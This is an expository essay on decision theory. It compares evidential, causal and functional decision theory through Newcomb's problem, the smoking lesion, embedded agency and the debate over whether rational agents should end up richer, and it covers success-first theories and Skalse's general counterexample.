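# What an agent should count as winning in decision theory

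## Expected utility and the question of what winning means

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, most often a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) summarizes the orthodox view as the maxim that an agent facing uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected value, where the agent's own standards determine value.

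An agent that follows the maxim does as well as it can or, as many theorists put it, wins. An agent's success condition is whatever must hold for it to have won. The usual success condition is that the agent gets the most utility it could expect to get. This works for most everyday choices, but it splits into rival versions once somebody can predict the agent's choice or run a copy of the agent.

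### Expected utility

A student with an upcoming exam has two options, to study or not to study. Each option can lead to several outcomes, and her utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much she values it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses 5 for passing and having fun, 1 for passing without fun, −2 for failing with fun and −8 for failing without it. Her world model is the set of probabilities she assigns to how things are, including what would follow from each option. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't.

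The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Utilities measure strength of preference, and a person's attitude to gambles determines them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. Suppose she is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has 1, then Bangkok has 0.75. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among lotteries meet four conditions of consistency, then outcomes can be assigned utilities so that the person always prefers the lottery with the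 higher expected utility. The theorem does not restrict the outcomes, which can be sums of money or holidays and could also include facts about the agent itself, such as whether its beliefs are true.

### Three readings of one formula

The student could easily have gone wrong. Whether she passes or fails, she has more fun if she doesn't study, so a table with one column for passing and one for failing shows not studying ahead in both. The table misleads her because studying changes her chance of landing in the better column. The probabilities have to shift with the option, and decision theorists disagree about how they should shift. The general formula is

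EU(a) = Σ P(o, if a) × U(o)

where a is an action, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o, if a) is its probability in the hypothetical case where the agent does a. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, present three theories as three readings of that "if".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a). The agent asks how likely each outcome is given the news that it does a, and picks the action that would be the best news.

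Causal decision theory (CDT) uses P(o | do(a)). The "do" stands for an intervention, an idea Yudkowsky and Soares take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent sets the action to a in its world model, recalculates everything the action causes, and leaves the rest unchanged. It picks the action with the best expected effects.

Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, uses P(o | do(my decision procedure outputs a)). A decision procedure here is a fixed function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns a choice. The agent supposes that the function returns a, and changes everything in its model that depends on the function, including any other place where somebody runs it or predicts it. Two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine only one of them showing a different sum. An FDT agent thinks of its choice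 and a good prediction of that choice in the same way.

FDT requires an agent to consider what would follow if its decision function returned a different output. But a fixed function can't return anything else, so this is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the wider kind of dependence that FDT relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

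In the student's case the three theories agree, because studying is correlated with passing only because it causes passing. They also agree about value. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who held that decision theories are not "competing theories of value" and differ only over the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its actions. On this view, the whole dispute is about what goes into the hypothetical cases, not about the utility function.

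### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor who gets such forecasts right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to take only that box. The contents of the boxes can no longer change. The agent cares only about money, and its utility is linear in dollars.

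For an agent that follows EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is strong evidence that the box is empty, so its expected value is only 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and the agent takes one box.

Because its choice has no effect on the contents, an agent that follows CDT uses the same probability p that the opaque box is full whichever choice it makes. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she will almost always have left the opaque box empty, and the agent typically leaves with $1,000.

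An agent that follows FDT calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two, but for a different reason. To forecast the choice, the predictor had to build some model of the agent's decision procedure. When the agent supposes that its procedure outputs "two boxes", it also supposes that the model did, and that the opaque box is probably empty, so it takes only the opaque box.

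According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, philosophers have argued over the right answer for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. One-boxers point out that they are the ones who end up rich. Two-boxers have an argument that is harder to refute than it first looks. In this argument, the agent has a friend who helped fill the boxes and wants to give good advice. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing, or full, since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The agent knows this without asking her, so one-boxing means going against the advice of everyone who knows all the facts.

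EDT and FDT give the same answer in Newcomb's problem but different answers in the following case. Suppose that a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The textbook's utilities are 1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither smoking nor cancer, −9 for smoking with cancer, and −10 for cancer without smoking. An agent thinks its chance of cancer is 80% if it smokes and 20% if it doesn't, because smoking is a sign of the gene. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so the agent abstains, even though it is sure that abstaining does not prevent cancer. Under CDT, the agent smokes, because smoking is better by 1 whether or not it gets cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares side with CDT here because a gene, unlike a predictor, does not model the agent's reasoning. Under some refined versions of EDT, including Ellery Eells's,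 the agent smokes, but it also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies raises the same issue without a predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, it gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each knows that the other reasons in the same way. A causal agent notes that it cannot affect the twin and that defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so both defect and get $1,000 each. Agents that follow EDT or FDT cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

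### Agents inside their world

A predictor can model an agent, and a twin can duplicate it, only because the agent is part of the world. The usual mathematics of choice leaves this out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the omission with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only through the screen and controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the input with the best result. He can hold the entire game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game.

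Emmy is an embedded agent, a physical part of the world that she models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such an agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Alexei can try out an input and see what happens, but Emmy's choice is one more fact about the world she is trying to reason about. Since she will take only one action, it is not obvious what it means to say that another would have been better.

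Four things can happen to Emmy that cannot happen to Alexei. The world may contain copies of her, which makes it unclear whether she is deciding for one body or several. Someone may predict what she will do. Something may damage her. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a cosmic ray that strikes a calculator's circuits and changes the number on its display, and the parts that do Emmy's thinking are no better protected. She may also be wrong about herself, because she is part of the world and too small to hold a detailed and accurate model of it.

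The usual success condition starts to seem incomplete here. Alexei only has to get the most utility, because his model, though it may be uncertain, includes the true game among its possibilities, the game cannot affect his thinking, and it is clear which part of the situation is the agent. Emmy could fail to meet any of those three conditions.

### Other candidates for success

EDT, CDT and FDT all maximise expected utility, but in Newcomb's problem one-boxing comes out $979,000 ahead under EDT and FDT, while two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead under CDT. "Most utility" therefore does not define winning until we specify which hypothetical cases count. John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, has suggested that it may also be the wrong definition, or only part of the right one.

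He made this suggestion in a forum discussion he began in September 2020 about predictive processing. LessWrong's *Predictive Processing* describes this as a theory in which the brain keeps a model of its surroundings, uses it to predict sensory input, and revises it when the predictions fail. Wentworth wanted to know what decision theory would go with it. Another contributor described planning by inference, in which an agent assumes that it will succeed and asks which actions are then probable. Wentworth replied that "success" here need not be a direct translation of winning the decision problem, since that translation is much of what makes the hard problems hard.

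He offered three candidates for what counts as success. An agent might succeed when its model of the world is accurate and the choices it makes in the model maximise utility as calculated there. It might succeed when the physical process that outputs its choices is equivalent to a certain program, so that nothing has corrupted the computation. Or it might succeed when the system can validly be described, in simplified form, as a utility maximiser, something that picks the best option.

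He noted that an agent could aim at both an accurate model and an uncorrupted computation. Under any of the three candidates, the agent would act both to get utility and to maintain the conditions under which it counts as an agent with a sound model or a sound program.

These standards can give different results in the exam example. Suppose the student copies down her chances of passing the wrong way round, but then makes an arithmetic mistake that reverses the result, so she studies. She has made the winning choice by the usual standard, but her model was inaccurate and she did not do the calculation she intended, so she fails both of those conditions. A defender of the usual answer will reply that accuracy and correct arithmetic are worth having because they tend to bring utility. On this view, the student did not really fail, since she got the utility without them this time, and requiring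 them separately would count them twice.

Wentworth did not answer that objection, and he offered the candidates as things one could imagine, without formal definitions. Abstraction into a maximiser has the most written support, in his essay *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, where he says the approach has large holes. He was also unsure where the conditions should go. He had thought of them as part of the world model, because they are mostly claims about which parts of the world are models, running programs or agents, but by the end of the same reply he noticed that they could be built into the utility function. The two placements could lead to quite different behaviour. An agent that values accuracy for its own sake might give up money to get it, whereas an agent whose world model assumes accuracy might never check.

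## The argument that the rational agent should end up richer

The simplest measure of success is the payoff an agent actually collects, so the agent with the most money wins. A single round of Newcomb's problem proves little, because a two-boxer whom the predictor misjudges leaves with $1,001,000, more than any one-boxer can get. People who hold this view therefore compare averages over many rounds, and one-boxers average more. Their taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", gives its name to the resulting argument against CDT.

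### The argument step by step

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, defend the argument, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT tells anyone who faces the problem to take the foreseeably worse option.

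Ahmed and Price conclude that taking one box is rational and that CDT is wrong.

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that one-boxers average more at any accuracy above 50.05%. At 51%, they average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. These figures depend on the predictor being as accurate as the agent believes. Nozick's original presentation mentioned only the agent's confidence in the predictor, and Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that confidence alone doesn't determine the real averages. We have to stipulate that the agent's beliefs match the true chances, and two-boxers usually accept this.

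The averages also have to apply to the person who is choosing. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a game-show contestant only one question, whether she is a philosophy graduate student. If she is one, and knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. She then can't use the average for all contestants to judge what one-boxing would bring her. A proper Newcomb problem has to rule out private knowledge of this kind.

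"One-boxing does better" can mean that people who take one box end up richer than people who take both, or that a given person would end up richer by taking one box than by taking both. Two-boxers accept the first claim but deny the second, and the average winnings of the two groups support only the first.

The argument also needs a premise to get from the averages to a verdict on CDT, namely that rational agents choose the option with the highest average return. Wells objects in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an option's average return, in this sense, is its expected utility under EDT, so the premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation: agents who follow EDT get richer, and the best explanation is that EDT gives them better advice. Two-boxers then need a better explanation of why those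 agents get richer.

### Riches for the irrational

Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in 1978 that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays people well for irrationality that she foresees, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis gave the same reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), writing that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to take by the time they chose. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice does not cause the reward.

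Greene thinks this reply is a little too generous to the two-boxer. The predictor pays agents it predicts will one-box, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. In his view, causal theorists should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off here.

Lewis also concluded that one-boxers don't have to agree that a good enough predictor could make rational people poor, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor leaves the million only when he expects the agent to make the choice that EDT condemns. If EDT condemns two-boxing, then two-boxers can expect the million, so EDT recommends two-boxing after all. The same reasoning applies if EDT condemns one-boxing. If EDT condemns neither, the predictor never leaves the million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and EDT does condemn one-boxing. Every case ends in contradiction, so nobody could carry out this policy and announce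 it convincingly.

So in a single choice like this one, an EDT agent can never expect to lose a fortune by following its theory, but a CDT agent sometimes can. One-boxers may count this against CDT, while two-boxers may reply that it proves nothing, because EDT favors whatever acts are correlated with being rich. Lewis called the result a standoff.

### Which agents face the same choice

Wells supports the two-boxers' explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and other people tend to take both. One-boxers will then be much richer on average, yet nobody would advise one-boxing. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent already knows her eye colour and her choice gives her no further evidence about it.

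Newcomb's problem looks similar to the blue-eyes case if the predictor works from a brain scan. Suppose the scan detects a neural property that one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. People with the property usually find a full box, and people without it usually find an empty one. But the cases differ in a way that matters to an evidential theorist, because the agent in Newcomb's problem doesn't know what the scan found, and her choice is evidence about it.

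Suppose a comparison of payoffs is fair only if the agents are alike except in their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. Both sides can accept this rule, but they apply it differently. On a causal reading, a choice makes a difference only to its effects. The contents of the box are not an effect of the choice, so they must be the same for both agents, and comparing typical one-boxers with typical two-boxers is unfair. On an evidential reading, a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for, so the contents may vary with the choice and the comparison is fair. The argument therefore counts against CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, so it does not settle the dispute.

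Schwarz reaches a similar verdict in *Why ain'cha rich?*, which discusses Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Ahmed groups agents by the information they have when they choose, so everyone in Newcomb's problem belongs to the same group. Schwarz groups them by the facts outside their control, which separates people with a full box from people with an empty one. He compares the standard argument to a dinner at which the host offers known causal theorists a five-star menu and known evidential theorists a choice between rotten meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Schwarz admits that he can't justify his own grouping without begging the question, and he doesn't think Ahmed can justify his either.

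A separate objection is to the defence that poor two-boxers never had an opportunity to get more. In cases named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a person acts on her own initiative, but a hidden mechanism would have made her do the same thing if she had been about to do otherwise. Defenders of these cases usually say that she had no opportunity to do otherwise. According to *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, anyone who accepts this cannot also defend two-boxers by saying that they had no opportunity to get more. The objection doesn't affect people who reject that description of Frankfurt cases.

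### Wealth and wealth creation

Two-boxers could respond by denying any link between rationality and riches. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a link they can accept. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe eventually proposes that we judge agents by the wealth their choices create. This is what the agent gets minus what she would have got from the other option with the same contents in the boxes.

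Suppose that 1,000 people take one box, 1,000 take both, and the predictor is right about 90% of each group.

| Choice | Opaque box | People | Each collects | Other choice would have paid | Choice added |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One box | Full | 900 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
| One box | Empty | 100 | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | Full | 100 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | +$1,000 |
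| Both boxes | Empty | 900 | $1,000 | $0 | +$1,000 |

One-boxers collect $799,000 more on average. But two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers both among people with a full box and among people with an empty one. One-boxers do better overall because 90% of them have a full box, compared with 10% of two-boxers. Chloe compares one-boxers to heirs, whose fortunes are little evidence of how well they invest.

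Erica suggests measuring earnings by how much a person's fortune grows when they choose, which would credit Erica with the million. Chloe answers with a version in which the predictor pays the million into the agent's bank account the day before, and the agent decides only whether to take the extra $1,000. By Erica's measure, one-boxers would now earn nothing, although the two versions are alike in every way that matters. Chloe therefore compares each result with the alternative rather than with the agent's fortune beforehand.

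Sometimes every option wastes money. In another of Gallow's games, the predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the agent not to choose, and she is right 80% of the time. Whichever door the agent chooses contains $20 on average, while the other contains $80. Chloe does not want to call both choices irrational, so she calls an option irrational only if it wastes more than the alternative. Both doors waste $60, so she allows either choice.

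The same rule gives an awkward result when the options are less alike. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take Y, and is empty otherwise. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking X brings $10 on average, which is $10 less than Y would have brought. Taking Y brings $20, which is $70 less than X would have brought on average. Chloe's rule requires her to take X because that choice forgoes less money, so she ends up with half as much on average as Erica, who takes Y. Chloe accepts this result, holding that circumstances can leave rational people poor.

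Erica says that she gave up $1,000 to get a million, and Chloe replies that the million was there anyway. Erica agrees that she didn't cause it, but she thinks she deserves credit for the million because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that the million is there. The dialogue ends without settling this. Chloe's figures depend on a causal reading of what the other choice "would have paid". On an evidential reading, two-boxing is worth $101,000 on average to a one-boxer, and one-boxing adds $799,000. Gallow has given two-boxers a coherent link between riches and rationality, but a one-boxer has no reason to adopt it.

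### Success-first decision theory

Greene thinks the two sides disagree about what to test. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who varies a treatment and holds fixed whatever the treatment doesn't affect. If we vary the agent's act, the prediction stays the same, and taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If we instead vary the agent's decision theory, the prediction can change too, because a good predictor responds to how the agent decides. In that case, theories that recommend one-boxing make their users rich.

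Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its justification is that its users do well in this second kind of experiment. False beliefs, poor abilities and bad luck can all keep people from getting what they want, and he finds it odd to think of rationality as one more obstacle. These thought experiments give agents accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate. Payoffs must not depend directly on which theory an agent follows, since we would learn nothing about CDT's merits if a demon killed everyone who used it.

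Greene argues that EDT's success in Newcomb's problem does not generalise. Suppose that both boxes are transparent. An agent that follows EDT takes both boxes if it sees the million, because it prefers a certain $1,001,000 to a certain $1,000,000, and it also takes both if it sees an empty box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so agents that follow EDT usually get $1,000, as do agents that follow CDT. A theory that recommends leaving the $1,000 even when the million is visible would make its users rich, so anyone who takes one box because one-boxers are richer has the same reason to prefer that theory to EDT.

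A success-first theory must also avoid treating every correlation as a reason to act. In the smoking case, neither the agent's act nor its decision theory affects whether it gets cancer, so a success-first theory should recommend smoking, whereas simple EDT recommends against it.

Greene finds problems with each of several candidates. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans it has made, so it takes one box if it resolved to do so before the prediction. If it hears about the game only afterwards, it takes both. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory does not require an earlier resolution, because the agent follows the plan it would have chosen from its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. Greene argues that Meacham's theory must evaluate plans causally to pass the smoking test. The best plan in Newcomb's problem then depends on whether the prediction has already happened,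 and an agent without evidence has no clear way to assign that a probability. Greene mentions FDT as a possible solution but doesn't claim that it works. He suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate experiment.

Two-boxers can accept all of these results. As Schwarz says, everyone agrees that if you could settle how you will decide before the predictor acts, you should settle on one-boxing. The person standing in front of the boxes no longer has that option. Greene's experiments show which theory it pays to have, but a further argument is needed to show that a rational person must follow that theory when doing so costs her $1,000. Greene also accepts that his experiments don't test an agent's rationality if the prediction was made before she was born, since her theory could not have influenced it.

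### How the predictor does it

Most of this debate leaves the predictor's method unspecified. In an August 2026 paper, Neal argues that the right choice depends on that method and that CDT recommends the right choice in each case.

A realistic predictor could sort people into categories, using facts such as their education and blood pressure, and predict the most common choice in each category. Its accuracy would be modest, but high enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal thinks once people picture the process in this much detail, they will see that they should take both boxes, because their category is already fixed and thinking will not change what is in the box.

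He argues that near-perfect prediction would instead require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as it would be on a functionalist view of the mind, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she gives each possibility a 50% chance and cares about what the real participant collects. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing then has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of causing a loss of $1,000, so CDT recommends one box.

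The theories don't conflict in the simulation case, but that doesn't settle which is right when they do. Here a one-boxer's choice may create the million, so even Chloe could give her credit for it. Neal acknowledges that some people will think this breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. His verdict on the realistic cases rests on intuition, which one-boxers may not share. Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were only 60% accurate, but Neal believes that many people would still take only one.

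### Turning the argument against EDT

If ending up poorer counts against CDT in Newcomb's problem, it should also count against EDT in any problem where EDT's followers end up poorer. Schwarz describes such a case, which Frank Arntzenius proposed in 2008. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever she hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. An agent who follows EDT therefore loses 70 cents per game on average, whereas one who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

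Ahmed and Price draw on Michael Dummett's work on when it makes sense to believe in backward causation to argue that the example is subtly incoherent. They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. As Schwarz explains Ahmed's view, an agent who knows she will win should look only at winning bets, and among those, bets on the Red Sox pay more. But two-boxers make the same kind of complaint about the averages in Newcomb's problem.

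Wells tries to answer the complaint with a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, people who take it for free gain $1,000 and people who pay lose $2,000. Both theories recommend taking it for free, and the people who do so end up richer on average because they chose more sensibly.

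He then adds a light and a predictor who forecasts whether the agent will pay for the box. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take the box for free. It is off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay. Otherwise, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

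Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent follows EDT. If the light is on, paying for the box is a sure sign of the cheque and brings $3,000, while taking it for free carries a one-in-three chance of the bill and brings about $2,667 on average. If the light is off, paying loses about $3,667 on average, while taking the box for free is a sure sign of the bill and loses $4,000. The agent foresees that it would pay for the box whatever it saw, so it spends $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. On average it loses $1,000, while an agent that follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000.

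Ahmed replies that the two agents don't face the same choice, because they have different beliefs about what they will do later. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where a committed two-boxer expects an empty box and a committed one-boxer expects a full one. If such a difference makes the comparison unfair, the argument fails in Newcomb's problem, the case it was designed for.

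Weatherson's own example avoids the difference in beliefs. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and then plays Up or Down. A demon has reliably predicted her plan but has not seen the coin. He sees her move and guesses how the coin landed. If he did not expect the move, or if it gives him no information about the coin, he guesses at random. The player's payoffs are as follows.

| Coin | Move | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
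|---|---|---:|---:|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, a demon who predicted Up guesses at random, so Up is worth 34 on average and Down is worth 22. If he predicted Down, Up makes him guess heads and is worth 40, while Down is worth 44. EDT values each move as if the demon had predicted it, so it compares 34 with 44 and recommends Down. Its followers get 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's rule compares Up's advantage if the demon predicted Up, which is 12 (34 − 22), with Down's advantage if he predicted Down, which is only 4 (44 − 40). A player who follows it therefore always chooses Up, so the demon learns nothing from her moves and she averages 127.

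Followers of Gallow's theory still do worse in Newcomb's problem, so Weatherson does not conclude that the theory is right. He points out that if the payoff of 400 were any positive number below 60, EDT's followers would be richer. The agent can get that payoff only after heads, where the theories agree, so it is irrelevant to the one decision on which they differ. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT cannot consistently use the argument. He leaves open whether it is available to defenders of theories like FDT, which do not evaluate each choice only by what can still follow from it.

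Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use a case with no unusual predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light. If the coin landed tails, the light is red with 90% probability and otherwise green. If it landed heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain he would make the same choice each time he saw red. John sees a red light.

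If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that he faces torture. If he pays, the red light might be one he arranged himself, so it is weaker evidence of tails. In one version of the case, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his confidence should then be about 87%. EDT recommends paying, because paying lowers his confidence that he will be tortured, although it does nothing to prevent the torture. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar. Some philosophers deny that seeing red "now" gives John any evidence beyond the fact that he sees red at least once, and on that view EDT would not recommend paying. The 87% version avoids this objection by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order, so that no two red lights look the same.

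If 1,000 prisoners pay and 1,000 don't, the kidnappers torture about 500 in each group. Those who don't pay see about 1,000 red lights in total, and future victims see 900 of them. Those who pay see about 1,090, and future victims see 945 of them. Paying lowers the proportion seen by future victims from 90% to 87% only by adding red lights, and it costs the group $1,090. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore repeat Ahmed and Price's four steps with paying in place of two-boxing, and conclude that EDT recommends the foreseeably worse option.

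The result is good evidence that paying is a mistake. Someone could still defend EDT by counting torture per red light instead of per prisoner, but that would be a strange way to count, since John cares about whether he will suffer. Deciding what to count is harder in Newcomb's problem. The one-boxers' extra money is evidence that they chose well only if people with a full box and people with an empty one faced the same choice.

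## Whether there is a neutral way to score decision theories

The argument from riches stalls because the two sides can't agree on whom to compare. They could avoid this if they first agreed to score decision theories by putting followers of each theory through the same problems and seeing who gets the most utility. Yudkowsky and Soares use such a measure, "utility achieved", which is the average utility we expect an agent to get if it faces a problem repeatedly. They expect that an agent facing Newcomb's problem and then the smoking case will score best if it takes one box and smokes. Of the three theories, only FDT recommends both choices.

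Anyone who scores decision theories has to choose which problems to include, whether to score acts, policies or whole theories, and from which moment to calculate expected utility. (A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation it might meet.) Each of these choices can change which theory scores highest.

### Which problems count

Some problems are useless as tests of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of picking whichever action comes first alphabetically. The rule does badly in most situations, but its followers would do very well if a reliable predictor rewarded them and punished everyone else. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is similarly rigged in favour of EDT and FDT.

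Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a decision problem should be fair, meaning that its payoffs depend on what agents choose, or on predictions of what they will choose, and don't directly reward or punish agents for the procedure they use to decide. The alphabet predictor is unfair because it pays people for their method, so someone who picked the same actions for better reasons would get nothing, whereas Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons.

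A two-boxer has grounds to resist this condition. The prediction has already been made when the agent chooses, and on a causal view she has no more control over it than over the procedure she started with. Scoring the theories only on problems that both sides accept, in which an act is correlated only with its own effects, would produce a tie because, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, all three theories recommend the same acts in those problems.

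Even under the more generous condition, no theory does best everywhere. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes how to construct, for any decision theory X, a problem in which X does worse than some rival. An agent may take one of two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000, and the other is opaque. The organiser works out what X recommends in this problem. If X permits taking the opaque box, he leaves it empty. Otherwise, he puts $2,000 in it. The agent knows all this.

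| X permits | Opaque box contains | A follower of X gets | A rival's follower can get |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose the organiser sets up the boxes for FDT. An FDT agent reasons that if its procedure outputs "opaque", the opaque box is empty, so it takes the transparent box and gets $1,000. A CDT agent who faces the same boxes works out that FDT forbids taking the opaque box, so that box must contain $2,000, and takes it. Adding a clause to FDT that requires taking the opaque box in this problem doesn't help, because the organiser can then set up the boxes for the amended theory. Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one action. A theory that sometimes permits none could avoid this kind of counterexample, but it would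 give the agent no advice in those cases.

This problem seems to pass the fairness test. The organiser doesn't need to know which theory the agent follows or predict what she will do, and the agent's payoff depends only on which box she takes. Causal theorists complain that Newcomb's problem gives one-boxers better options, but that complaint doesn't apply here because the boxes' contents are the same for everyone.

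Excluding every problem whose description mentions a decision theory would not ensure neutrality, because a problem can favour one theory without mentioning any. A forum post, *How can we compare decision theories?*, suggests a way to construct such a problem. If theories A and B really differ, they must recommend different acts in some scenario. A predictor simulates the agent in that scenario and puts $1,000,000 in an envelope if she does what B recommends. This favours B's followers, although the predictor looks only at what they choose.

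Skalse also considers whether the follower of X and her rival face the same problem, and he distinguishes three kinds of equivalence. Two situations are physically equivalent if they have the same possible states and actions, with the same consequences and utilities. They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before they choose, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. In his two-box problem, the agents' situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But if each agent knows her own theory, they disagree about how likely the opaque box is to be full given that they take it, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent. Someone who thinks epistemic equivalence is what matters can say that X did not lose, because its follower and the rival faced different problems.

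A defender of FDT who answers Skalse in this way gives up some of the best-known evidence for FDT. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent and a CDT agent who know their own theories can each foresee what they will do and infer what the opaque box contains. They then have different beliefs, so by the same standard they face different problems and we can't compare their winnings. We could compare them only if the agents couldn't predict their own choices.

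Another defence is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But a follower of the rival theory surely isn't wrong to take the $2,000. So what is rational would depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

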